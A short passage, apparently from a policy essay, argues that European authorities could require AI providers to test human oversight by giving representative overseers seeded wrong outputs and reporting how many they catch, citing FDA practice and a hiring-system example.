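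These are good reasons not to write one sample size or pass mark into law for every AI system, but they are weaker as reasons not to require any test with users. For years the FDA has set no maximum failure rate. Instead, it specifies who must take part and what they must attempt, and requires manufacturers to explain the failures. European authorities could ask a provider to give representative overseers some wrong outputs, report how many the overseers caught, and explain why that is good enough. For the hiring system, a first version of this test would need a few dozen recruiters and a set of CVs with known errors in the ranking.
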